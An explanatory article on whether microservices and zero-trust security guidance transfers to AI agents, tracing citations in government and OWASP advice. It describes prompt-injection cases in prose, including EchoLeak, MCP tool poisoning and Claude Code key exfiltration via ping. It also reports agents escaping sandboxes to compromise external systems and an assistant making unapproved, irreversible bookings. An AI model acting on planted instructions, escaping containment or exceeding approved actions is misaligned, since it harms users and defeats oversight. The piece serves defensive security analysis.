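# How security guidance written for microservices is used to justify safeguards for AI agents

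## Microservices, AI agents and the security guidance written for each

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by operating other software. Organisations now let them read mail, change records and spend money, and government agencies have begun to publish advice on securing them. That advice often relies on older guidance that engineers wrote for microservices, cloud infrastructure and web applications, without studying agents. Whether the older guidance can support the newer advice depends on how closely, and in which respects, agents resemble those earlier systems.

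### What a microservice is

A microservice is a small program that does one job and works with others over a network to make up an application. An online shop might have separate microservices for its catalogue, stock, payments and refunds, each with its own code and perhaps its own team. The older design, the monolith, puts these jobs into a single program. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives mostly practical reasons for splitting an application up. A small codebase is quicker to write, test and release, and teams can work independently. The shop can also run more copies of the payment service before Christmas without running more copies of the catalogue.

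Splitting a program into microservices makes it harder to secure. Inside a monolith, one part of the program calls another within a single machine, where an outsider has little chance to interfere. Between microservices, the same call crosses a network, and the refund service has to establish who sent it. *Building Secure Microservices-based Applications Using Service-Mesh Architecture* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2020) lists the consequences. More services mean more connections to protect. Copies of a service start and stop as demand changes, and their network addresses change with them, so services can't rely on fixed addresses to find each other. There is also no longer a network perimeter inside which everything is safe, so engineers must treat every microservice as untrustworthy. Small faults can also spread. If the payment service slows down, every service that waits for it slows down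 too, and the whole shop can stop working.

### The SP 800-204 series

NIST addressed these problems in five Special Publications (SPs) that share the number 800-204. The first, NIST's *Security Strategies for Microservices-based Application Systems* (2019), is a general survey published on 7 August 2019. Chandramouli and Butcher's SP 800-204A followed in May 2020. SP 800-204B (Chandramouli, Butcher and Chetal, 2021) covers the rules for which service may do what. *Implementation of DevSecOps for a Microservices-based Application with Service Mesh* (Chandramouli, 2022) covers the automated process by which teams write, check and release code. The most recent, *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), was published in February 2024 and covers attackers who tamper with software before it reaches its users.

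The first volume is narrower than its title suggests. NIST's draft of March 2019 listed six layers at which a microservices application can be attacked: the hardware, the virtualisation software, the cloud provider, the communication between services, the code of the services, and the orchestration software that starts and places them. It covered only the communication between services. It assumed trustworthy hardware, referred readers to other NIST documents for virtualisation and the cloud, and put orchestration out of scope. It also excluded malicious or faulty code inside a service, which it treated as part of the separate discipline of secure software development. The final version kept that exclusion.

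The threats NIST lists fit that remainder. An attacker may register a malicious service in the directory that other services consult, or corrupt the directory so that requests go to the wrong place. Because the callers of a microservice are always programs, many of them remote, attackers can send automated traffic to try out stolen passwords, take over accounts, harvest data or overwhelm the service. A failing service may also bring down those that depend on it.

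NIST recommends several features to counter these threats, and they recur throughout the later literature. Service discovery is the directory where each running copy of a service registers its address, and NIST recommends securing it. Authentication and access management establish who is calling and what that caller may do. Secure communication protocols keep outsiders from reading or altering messages, and security monitoring checks traffic for signs of attack or failing performance. Load balancing spreads requests evenly over the copies of a service, and rate limiting caps how many requests a service accepts in a given time. A circuit breaker counts failed responses from one copy of a service and stops sending it requests when the failures pass a threshold. Engineers then have time to read the logs and repair the copy, and traffic resumes once it responds again.

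Chandramouli and Butcher recommend supplying these features through a service mesh, an infrastructure layer of proxies that authenticates, encrypts and controls traffic between microservices. Each proxy is a small program that runs beside one copy of a service and handles its traffic, so developers need not change the service's own code. The proxies communicate with each other only over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. Certificates should preferably last only hours, so that a thief has little time to use a stolen one. Chandramouli and Butcher concede that fine-grained authorisation, such as deciding whether a particular customer may have a particular refund, may still have to happen inside the microservice, because the full business logic exists only there.

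Zero trust, described in NIST's SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), applies this distrust of the network across a whole organisation. No user, device or program is trusted because of its location, so the organisation authenticates and authorises each request for access. The organisation also assumes that an attacker is already inside, so it limits access to those who need it.

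### What an AI agent is, and how a tool call works

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step itself. A tool is conventional software, such as a database query or a payment function. The model only produces text, and the tools carry out the actions that some of that text specifies.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is the most widely backed official guidance on agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the five, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies say that agents, unlike earlier language-model systems, can accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, pursue goals and make long-term plans. An underspecified objective gives the intended result but not the steps to reach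 it; one of the agencies' examples of a goal is "minimise downtime for this server". They sort the risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability) and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

An agent also needs an agreed standard for connecting to tools and data, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, nine months after the last volume of the SP 800-204 series. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), traces a request through the parts of an MCP system, and the same path applies to a simpler case.

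Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that reads incoming emails and has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a £50 refund. The shop owes the refund when a parcel goes missing, but the refund tool checks only that the order number exists, so the model must judge whether a refund is due. A customer writes that the parcel for order 1182 never came, and the following happens.

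1. The shop's application assembles a single block of text from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the two tools and the customer's email, and passes it to the model.
2. The model produces a structured request that names the lookup tool and gives the order number.
3. The MCP client, a library inside the application, translates the request into a protocol message and sends it to an MCP server.
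4. The server matches the message to the right tool and runs it.
5. The tool queries the order database, which shows that the customer paid and that the carrier lost the parcel.
6. That record travels back along the same path, and the application adds it to the text in front of the model.
7. The model runs again on the longer text. It may now request the refund, look up another order, write a reply or stop.

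Ordinary code, not the model, accesses the payment system. The tool at the end of the chain can itself be a microservice behind a service mesh, with a certificate and a circuit breaker. When it is, part of the agent's system is the kind of software NIST wrote the series for, which is one reason the older guidance looks so natural here.

### The same refund in fixed code

A conventional refund microservice, by comparison, receives an order number from a form on the shop's website. It checks that the order exists, that the customer paid, that the carrier has recorded a loss, and that the shop has not already refunded the order. If all four checks succeed, it calls the payment service to send £50; otherwise it returns an error. A developer wrote these checks, and a colleague can read them. The same request against the same records always gives the same answer.

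| | Refund microservice | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next action? | The developer, when writing the code | The model, on each pass through the loop |
| Does anyone know the task in advance? | Yes: check one order, then pay or refuse | Only in outline: deal with whatever the email raises |
| Can data change the behaviour? | Only along branches in the code, unless the code has a flaw | Yes: the email is part of the text from which the model selects its next action |
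| Is an error visible as an error? | Usually, as an error code, a timeout or a crash | Often not, since a mistaken refund is a successful payment |

The first two rows concern what an engineer can specify in advance. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend limiting the services that each proxy can reach. For the refund microservice, the list is short and complete, because its code calls only the order records and the payment service. The agent's designer can also list its two tools, but that doesn't determine in what order the agent will use them, how often, or on what grounds. One email may concern two orders, a wrong address and a complaint about the driver. Three lookups and one refund might be the right response or the wrong one, and a list of permitted tools would allow them either way. Under MCP, even the list can be provisional, since NSA counts agents' ability to call new tools while they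 run among the protocol's risks.

The third difference is how data affects decisions. The microservice uses the order number to select a record, and the customer's wording doesn't affect the decision. The agent receives everything as text, including the shop's instructions, the email and the results of earlier tool calls, and any of it can affect what the model does next. NSA gives the example of a travel assistant. One agent may connect a request with an earlier email about holiday plans, while another treats it as a new query, and an attacker can exploit this by preparing the context in advance. NSA says such non-deterministic behaviour often falls outside the scope of traditional information security practice. An attacker may also write instructions to the agent in the email, which is called prompt injection. Even without an attacker, a customer who writes three paragraphs about a ruined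 birthday might get a refund when another customer with the same order and a shorter email would not.

A microservice that cannot reach the payment service returns an error code or times out, and monitoring software can count either. But if the agent misreads an email and refunds an order that arrived safely, the refund tool receives a valid order number, pays, and correctly reports that the payment succeeded. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar, invented case in which a procurement agent has excessive permissions. An attacker gains those permissions through a minor tool and approves payments under the agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

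In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case with smaller stakes. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant reserved classes outside the permitted period by making unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had asked for the bookings but had not explicitly approved the method.

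The difference between the microservice and the agent is one of degree. If the microservice's developer had forgotten the fourth check, the service would pay some customers twice and report success both times, and no service mesh would stop it. NIST's SP 800-204 could leave that kind of bug to secure software development, an existing discipline in which people review code, test it and correct the faulty line for every later request. The agent's decision to refund has no such line to correct, and errors of this kind are a large part of the problem for an agent.

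### Transfer assumptions and silent failures

These differences matter when someone applies a safeguard that worked for the microservice to the agent and cites the old experience as the reason. A transfer assumption is something that must be true in the new setting for a result from the old one to apply there. Suppose the shop put a circuit breaker in front of its refund microservice, and outages stopped spreading. It now puts one in front of the agent's refund tool to halt the agent if it starts making mistakes. The old result supports the new use only if two transfer assumptions hold. The agent's mistakes must appear as failed responses, because the breaker counts nothing else, and they must occur often enough to pass the threshold before the shop loses much money. Both assumptions are about agents, and even a long record of success with microservices contains no observations of either.

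A silent failure occurs when a control reports normal operation while the harm its owner installed it to prevent takes place. If the agent sends £50 refunds to forty people whose parcels arrived, every payment succeeds, the circuit breaker never trips, and the monitoring screen shows a healthy service with good response times. The shop finds out only if somebody checks the refunds against the carrier's records. The definition mentions the owner's purpose because circuit breakers were not designed to catch mistaken refunds, so a breaker that ignores them fails silently only if the shop relies on it to catch them.

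When a certificate expires, all refunds stop at once, customers complain, and an engineer replaces it the same afternoon. The shop can also discover a false transfer assumption this way, if a borrowed control breaks the agent outright. If the control fails silently, the shop may instead count each month without a visible problem as further evidence that the control works.

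## What agent guidance cites from infrastructure and web security

Advice to protect an agent with mutual TLS or a circuit breaker may rest on a measurement, another organisation's advice, a comparison with older software, or no stated source. A reader looking for the transfer assumptions must first identify which of these the advice rests on. The main official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies and, on MCP, from the NSA alone. OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its list of common security flaws in web applications, has published a list of risks for agents that both governments and companies now cite.

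### The three documents

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025, with help from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The list numbers the risks ASI01 to ASI10 and suggests mitigations. ASI01 is goal hijacking, in which an attacker's text steers an agent towards the attacker's goals. ASI07 is insecure communication between agents, and ASI08 is cascading failures, in which one agent's fault spreads to others.

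*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), which summarises OWASP's work on agents, lists several mitigations familiar from NIST's microservices series, including mutual TLS between agents, short-lived credentials and circuit breakers. It also lists controls with no obvious counterpart in that series, such as checking an agent's intent while it runs.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, bases its list on expert judgement informed by incidents. It describes thousands of comments and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and the Alan Turing Institute.

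The three documents are not independent. The six agencies' joint guidance gives OWASP's list as further reading. The NSA is one of the six, and its MCP paper refers readers to the joint guidance for general advice. OWASP consulted NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is also one of the six. All three documents recommend sandboxing, which means running a program where it can reach only what its operator allows, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than three independent judgements would be.

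### Four kinds of borrowing

A *cited result* is a measurement or an observed event from the older field. If a document cited a study in which outages fell after engineers installed circuit breakers, the reader could look up which systems it covered and compare them with an agent.

A *cited recommendation* points to another organisation's advice. For example, the six agencies tell organisations to align agent controls with zero trust and link to NIST's SP 800-207. The reader then has to trace that advice back to its evidence, if it has any.

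The NSA compares MCP to early web protocols because MCP's designers left much unspecified, which gave developers freedom but made it unclear how to use MCP safely. The comparison is a reason to expect similar problems, but it doesn't show that the fixes that eventually worked for the web will work for MCP.

The official guidance most often gives a *control with no source*. For example, the six agencies tell developers to use mutual TLS for every call between agents, and between agents and services, without citing anything.

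Guidance doesn't always need to cite a source for a safeguard. If a sandbox has no flaws and blocks all network access, the program inside can't send data out, whatever that program does. This follows from how a sandbox works, so nobody needs to study agents to establish it. But only tests on emails with malicious instructions can show how many of those instructions a filter catches.

### What each recommendation rests on

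The table lists the main borrowed controls. Its OWASP material comes from an October 2025 draft of the entry on cascading failures and from slides that one of the list's leaders presented in January 2026.

| Recommendation | Source cited | What the source covers | Does the text admit a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies: mutual TLS for calls between agents and services | None | – | Not at that point |
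| Six agencies: zero trust | NIST SP 800-207 | Access by users, devices and programs to an organisation's resources | Not at that point |
| Six agencies: isolation and rate limits | None | – | Not at that point |
| Six agencies: validate and sanitise inputs | None | – | Yes: input controls only "partially mitigate" many risks |
| NSA: check structured data before using it | OWASP's 2017 entry on insecure deserialisation, for the risk only | Web applications | Yes: the data may also contain text for a model to interpret |
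| NSA: protect sessions against theft and replay | OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, chapter V7 | Sessions between users and web applications | No: "readily applicable" |
| NSA: sandbox tools and limit their permissions | None | – | Not at that point |
| OWASP draft: circuit breakers | A Google chapter and a US laboratory report, in a reading list | Large online services; complex networks | Yes: three differences |
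| OWASP slides: mutual authentication, rate limits, sandboxing | None | – | Yes, for zero trust: "alone is not enough" |

When the agencies and the NSA borrow a control, they cite recommendations, draw analogies or simply name the control. Neither official document cites a result to support a control it borrows.

The mutual TLS recommendation shows why a source would help. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend mutual TLS to prove identity and encrypt traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give another reason, which is to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS doesn't provide this. A record of the connection may prove that the holder of a certificate took part, but both sides hold the keys that protect the messages, so the record can't prove to an outsider which side wrote a given one. For that, the sender has to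 sign the message itself, which the agencies recommend separately for authorised commands. The mistake isn't specific to agents, since the same reasoning applies to two microservices, but a citation would have led a reviewer to a text that gives the usual reasons for mutual TLS.

In NIST's guidance for microservices, rate limits mainly protect a service from overload. The six agencies recommend them for agents to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. An attacker who needs only one payment doesn't have to send many requests, so experience with overloaded services can't show how well a rate limit serves these other purposes, even if the component is identical.

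The NSA's use of OWASP's web guidance is more specific. Programs often serialise data, turning a structured object into a string that the receiver uses to rebuild the object. If the receiver does this carelessly, an attacker can send a string that makes it run the attacker's code. The NSA notes that MCP has the same weakness and cites OWASP's 2017 entry on it. Next to the citation, it explains that MCP differs because a message may also contain text that a model will interpret, so an attacker may not need to send any code. The OWASP entry is weak evidence of how common the problem was, since OWASP included it based on an industry survey rather than counted cases.

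For sessions, the NSA relies on OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a set of requirements for testing web applications. MCP often uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and the protocol does not require developers to make the tokens expire or to replace them regularly. Websites have had this problem for years, and an MCP client and server are ordinary web software in this respect, so applying the standard to them is reasonable. The reference is harder to check because the NSA cites chapter V7 without giving a version and omits the standard from its list of 25 cited works. Chapter V7 covers session management in version 5.0 of the ASVS, but error handling and logging in version 4.0.

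An appendix to the agencies' guidance lists zero trust, the ASVS, OAuth2 (a standard for granting one program limited access to another) and a US defence guide to software development only as prerequisites for introducing agents. Readers don't need evidence about agents to accept that an organisation that can't protect its passwords should not install one. The appendix therefore supports the view that these controls are necessary, but gives no reason to think they are sufficient.

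### Cascading failures: one citation followed to its source

ASI08 is the entry in OWASP's list with the clearest link to infrastructure. Henderson and Nagpal's October 2025 draft, *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, describes how an error can pass from one agent to the next. In one example, a planning agent wrongly concludes that the finance department has approved mass refunds. A second agent, which carries out plans, then pays thousands of refunds.

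The long reference list at the end of the draft has eleven entries under security research and industry reports, most of them about AI. Two from outside AI deal with cascading failures. One is a chapter from Google, and the other is a report on complex systems and networks from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Henderson and Nagpal do not connect either one to a particular claim or control. They also list the same four categories of software weakness and the same three vulnerabilities twice, which suggests that they were collecting background reading rather than supporting an argument.

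Google's chapter comes from *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), its engineers' book about keeping the company's services running. The chapter deals mainly with overload. When one server fails, its requests move to the remaining servers, which may then fail under the extra load. The laboratory's report, as its title indicates, is about complex systems and networks in general. A mistaken belief about refunds spreads differently from overload, with no server having too much work, every message arriving on time, and the second agent doing exactly what the first one asked.

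Henderson and Nagpal acknowledge three differences between agents and traditional systems. Agents influence each other's decisions without a human check at each step. Errors can persist in an agent's saved plans after someone corrects the original data. Agents can connect to new tools and to other agents while they run, which creates links that no designer mapped.

Microservices, like AI agents, can act without a human check. For example, no person approves each call from a refund microservice to the payment service. Errors can also persist in conventional databases long after their cause has gone. Agents differ more from microservices in that their connections aren't mapped in advance. Microservices also find each other at run time, but their developers have already decided which services will need to communicate.

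The draft also changes the meaning of "circuit breaker." NIST's circuit breaker only counts failed responses. Henderson and Nagpal use the term for checkpoints they propose wherever one agent passes work to another agent or to a tool. Each checkpoint would examine whether the output makes sense, serves the intended goal and complies with policy. Such a checkpoint might stop the mass refunds, which a breaker that counts failures would let through. But it would have to judge the content of a message, which is much harder than counting errors. Decades of experience with the older component would not show how reliable these checkpoints are.

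A draft's reading list shows what its writers consulted, but the published entry may have other grounds. Companies that sell security products still make the connection. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* recommends circuit breakers between the planning agent and the executing agent, offers a product that includes them, and lists Google's chapter as further reading beside OWASP's Top 10. Adversa AI, another vendor, contrasts agents with microservices, arguing that circuit breakers and human operators usually contain a fault in one microservice, whereas agents pass faults on faster than people can react. This is generous to microservices, since Google's chapter describes how faults cascade through conventional software.

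### SP 800-204 is missing from the citations

Neither the six agencies nor the NSA cites SP 800-204 or any of its later volumes. None of the NSA's 25 cited works is from NIST. The six agencies cite NIST publications on zero trust, secure software development and AI risk management. Henderson and Nagpal's draft cites only one NIST publication, the AI Risk Management Framework.

The agent guidance in these documents does not formally rely on NIST's microservices series. It recommends overlapping controls, but draws them from zero trust and general security practice. Companies use similar sources. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* lists SP 800-207 as its first reference, followed by NIST's more recent work on agents, Google's security framework for AI and OWASP's list.

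The Crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* is a more systematic example of this borrowing. It maps 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in established security frameworks. A company that already has to comply with one of those frameworks can use it to see which existing controls are relevant. However, each link is a cited recommendation and does not by itself show that the control has worked against the vulnerability.

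SP 800-207 is a somewhat better source for agents than its date suggests. Rose, Borchert and colleagues wrote it in 2020, before language models could operate tools, but they briefly discuss AI and other software agents that administer an organisation's security. They warn that an attacker might get such an agent to perform a task that the attacker isn't permitted to perform. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy, and the six agencies describe the same pattern in their invented case of the procurement agent. Rose and colleagues raised it as a risk that zero trust still had to deal with.

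The missing citation matters because the SP 800-204 series states its own limits. It does not cover faulty code inside a service, and it concedes that a mesh may be unable to decide who gets a refund. Both limits bear directly on an agent that misjudges a refund. If a list of best practices for agents includes mutual TLS without citing a source, a reader won't learn about either limit from it.

### Evidence about attacks and evidence about defences

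Nearly all the evidence about agents that the NSA cites concerns attacks. Of the 25 works it cites, 17 appear in the passages that describe security problems and real cases. Its recommendations cite four, all pages from the MCP project about its servers, registry and tools, and none of the four reports a test of a recommended control.

In one demonstration, researchers connected an MCP client to two servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into handing over WhatsApp messages without telling the user. The attack did not require breaking encryption or stealing a certificate. To avoid suspicion, the server gave a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use.

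Another of the NSA's cases supports using older guidance. MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, did not verify its input, so an attacker could run code remotely by sending crafted messages. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. The NSA describes it as a well-known weakness that resurfaced because people had neglected basic precautions. MCP Inspector is conventional software, so the usual rule about checking input applied to it without an analogy.

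OWASP's list has a similar imbalance. In their launch announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten. They name none for identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. The two controls that most clearly come from infrastructure, mutual TLS and circuit breakers, are meant to address insecure communication and cascading failures. The announcement cites no test of either control.

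*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, of which 451 fall within the scope of OWASP's list. Each of these has at least one of the list's ten codes, and 350 have more than one. The registry uses ASI08 only where the evidence shows a fault spreading beyond its origin, and ASI07 only where someone has forged, intercepted, replayed or altered a message between agents. The codes are meant to index what happened, and the registry warns against reading them as a measure of severity or real-world risk. The registry can supply cases that the original list lacked. To find out whether a circuit breaker would have prevented them, researchers would still need to compare agents with and without one.

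### The hedges

The NSA calls authentication, authorisation and input validation necessary, but says that agents bring new risks which established defences "do not adequately address". The six agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to reverse an action ahead of efficiency. They also say that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

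The same agencies argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, because they run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. They conclude that organisations should manage AI systems within existing security frameworks. This is compatible with the warnings, which mostly concern what the model may decide to do, whereas a stolen key is the same problem whether it belonged to a database or an agent. However, most of the recommendations are single lines in a list, so readers can't tell whether a given control addresses stolen keys, the model's decisions or both. Input validation is one of the few controls for which the agencies state a limit alongside the recommendation.

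In the EchoLeak attack, an attacker emails hidden instructions to someone who uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, it reads the instructions and sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker, using the victim's own permissions. Sotiropoulos (2026) writes in *Agentic Security*, the January slides, that zero trust still matters here but is not enough without permissions designed for agents, checks on content, monitoring and a separation of duties. It is not enough because Copilot was entitled to read every message it leaked.

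Engineers who try to apply such lists have to supply the missing detail themselves. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes OWASP's lists as useful for planning tests and designing controls, but hard to put into practice when choosing mitigations. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) goes through OWASP's ten risks for a coding assistant that runs on a developer's own computer. It assumes that malicious text has already reached the model, so it includes sandboxing to limit the damage. It leaves out filters for malicious content because the available products are not mature enough, and circuit breakers because they are irrelevant to this kind of agent.

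## Three views on whether the old guidance applies to agents

Security researchers disagree about how much to expect from these borrowed controls. Some think the principles behind the controls apply to agents unchanged, because the people who first set them out never assumed that programs were trustworthy. Others think the controls worked because conventional software has properties that agents lack. A third group judges each control separately, asking what must be true of agents for it to work and whether anyone has tested that.

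### Principles written for untrusted programs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is about computers that many people use at once. In its first example, an airline's booking system, a clerk may make and cancel reservations but may not print the passenger list. An intruder could be a legitimate user, and users could write their own programs. Tests on many general-purpose systems had all found a way past the protections. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

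Two of the eight principles recur throughout the debate about agents. Least privilege means giving a program or user only the permissions the job needs. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. An operating system can apply both from outside a program. For example, it can deny a program access to the payroll regardless of how the program works or why it requested access.

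NIST's microservices guidance is narrower here, since it leaves malicious or faulty code inside a service to a separate discipline. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote their general principles with such code in mind. The case for applying those principles to agents is therefore stronger than the case for applying mutual TLS or circuit breakers, which address problems between services.

Several recent papers argue that classical security principles still apply to agents. Kim et al. (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrids of language models and conventional software, and say they inherit the problems that led to those principles. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) presents its design as "the application of unchanged principles to this changed setting". Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents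 Should Employ Security Principles*, designed a framework called AgentSandbox to illustrate the idea. In AgentSandbox, a long-lived agent holds the user's personal data and creates a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent gets only the data the task needs and disappears afterwards, so if an attacker hijacks it while it books a flight, the hijacking lasts only until the booking is done.

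The fullest statement of the position is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere. They propose treating the model as an operating system treats an application, letting it request actions but giving it no authority of its own. A reference monitor, which nothing can bypass, checks every security-relevant action against a policy and allows or refuses it. The monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the operating system, but not the model, make up the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the whole to be secure. If these parts work, a forbidden action fails whether the request came from an attacker's text, a mistake or some goal of the model's own.

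In the online shop example, the monitor could block any refund unless the carrier has recorded a loss. Even a persuasive email then couldn't produce a refund for a parcel that arrived. This works because the shop can write the rule down, but such rules are harder to write for much of what people ask agents to do.

The usual alternative is to train the model to resist malicious text. The researchers consider this training useful but insufficient, because attackers have repeatedly defeated it, first in image classifiers and then in language models. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a longer, earlier paper by an overlapping team, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues argued that if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers can still exploit the other 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a model.

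Even researchers who think the old principles apply to agents disagree on this point. AgentSandbox stores part of its policy as prompts, which it refines automatically using the results of earlier tasks. Zhang and colleagues count this as least privilege. By the standard of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this design puts a language model back in the trusted computing base, although AgentSandbox also has a firewall with fixed rules.

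A harder objection is that capable agents will find holes in whatever confines them. In 2026, OpenAI was running internal training and evaluations with some of its models' safeguards switched off. With no outside attacker directing them, agents in separate sandboxes communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service meant for downloading software packages. They then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

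The researchers reply that OpenAI had not applied the principles fully. The sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the package service would make requests on an agent's behalf, so mediation was incomplete. The researchers could also have cited least common mechanism, another of the 1975 principles, which is based on the risk that anything users share could pass information between them. Impressively, Saltzer and Schroeder described this weak point fifty years early. But if every breach is attributed to a failure to apply the principles, no breach can be evidence against them. The researchers concede that full implementations are difficult to build and validate, particularly when containment relies on large general-purpose services. If a company like OpenAI struggles to apply a principle, that principle may protect few people even if it is correct.

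### Eleven attacks and five principles

The main evidence for the systems-security position is a set of eleven attacks on real products. One targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses but ran ping without it. Ping tests whether another computer is reachable, and it first looks up that computer's name. Instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys from the developer's machine and ping an address that contained them. The lookup sent the keys to the attacker.

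The researchers say this attack violated least privilege, because the agent didn't need access to every command with any argument at all times. They say it also violated secure information flow, because secrets reached an unknown destination. They classify all eleven attacks this way, using five principles. The totals in their summary table differ slightly from those in their written accounts of the cases.

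| Principle | What it requires | Attacks in the summary table | Attacks in the written accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the permissions the task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the trusted parts | 2 | 3 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data stays out of untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
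| Human weak link | The design allows for human error | 2 | 1 |

The discrepancies concern three attacks, on ChatGPT's memory, the code editor Cursor and OpenAI's browsing agent Operator. They don't affect the argument much, but they suggest that deciding which principle an attack violated is partly a matter of judgement.

Secure information flow is implicated in every case, on either count, partly because the researchers use the term broadly. Their definition concerns secrets that leak out, but they also apply it to an attack in which Devin, another coding agent, accepted instructions from an unknown source. That flow goes in the opposite direction and needs a different control. A category that fits all eleven attacks also does little to help a designer decide what to build first.

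A more serious difficulty is enforcing secure information flow, which requires a system to label each piece of data by its source or sensitivity and carry the labels along as programs use the data. The researchers call this an open problem for language models. A model mixes all its input together, so the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries every label from that input. In the shop, the agent reads a stranger's email before it requests a refund, so that request and every other request it makes after reading an email count as untrusted. The shop must then block them all, send them all to a person or start making exceptions.

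This problem is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a computer system called ADEPT that gave each output the highest security classification the program had encountered. They thought such systems were rare and their mechanisms incomplete, and they did not include secure information flow among their eight principles. This makes secure information flow, which all eleven attacks violate, one of the hardest principles to take from the older guidance.

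The method has its own weaknesses. The researchers started from successful attacks and looked for the principle each system had violated. Almost every attack on an agent involves access that turned out to be too broad, so anyone looking for a violated principle will probably find one. Showing that a principle would have prevented an attack would require building the control, repeating the attack against it, and counting the ordinary tasks the agent could no longer do. The researchers did not do this. Their sample is also narrow, because ten of the eleven attacks come from the published work of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher and co-author of the forerunner.

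Nine of the cases come with a note on possible defences, and each note includes a difficulty with them. Asking Operator's user to confirm every page would shift the burden of checking to someone who may lack the expertise or patience for it. Restricting Cursor to certain directories could make it less useful, because the directories it needs depend on the task.

One of the stronger cases for the position involves Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp could edit its own settings file, so an attacker's text could cause it to add malicious commands to the list it ran automatically. If the operating system had made that file read-only for the agent, Amp could not have made this change, whatever the model's output. This remedy is decades old, and understanding why it works doesn't require a theory of language models.

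### What conventional software supplied

Other researchers concede that an agent runs on ordinary infrastructure, but deny that guidance written for that infrastructure is therefore enough. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) gives four reasons why agent security doesn't reduce to cloud security, even though agents share containers, credentials and network connections with microservices.

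- Text can change what an agent does, as with the refund email, so a malicious document can redirect the agent without touching any authentication check.
- Microservices accept specific operations, in a set format, from callers with the right credentials. An agent's authority rests partly on sentences in its instructions and conversation, and the model can't reliably tell a legitimate sentence from a planted one.
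- Microservices keep little or no record of past work, or keep it within set bounds. Agents accumulate sensitive context from one session to the next.
- In a chain of microservices, each call carries credentials that limit what it may do. When one agent delegates to another, the user's intention travels as text that every agent along the way can alter or misread.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the single assumption that a program, once authenticated, will keep to its defined business logic. An agent's permission to read email lets it collect password-reset links as well as summarise meeting notes. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that whether an action is a violation depends on whose instruction led to it and what it was for. For example, a payment service receives the same request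 for a £50 refund whether the customer's parcel went missing or a hidden instruction in an email caused the agent to send it, but only the first refund is legitimate.

On this view, a borrowed control can work perfectly and still mislead its owner. When a refund passes mutual TLS and a permission check and appears in the log as a valid payment, an engineer used to microservices sees three familiar signs of safety, but none of them shows whether the shop owed the money. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a related concern about conventional computers, warning that a narrow concentration on protection mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, "may lead to false confidence" in the system as a whole.

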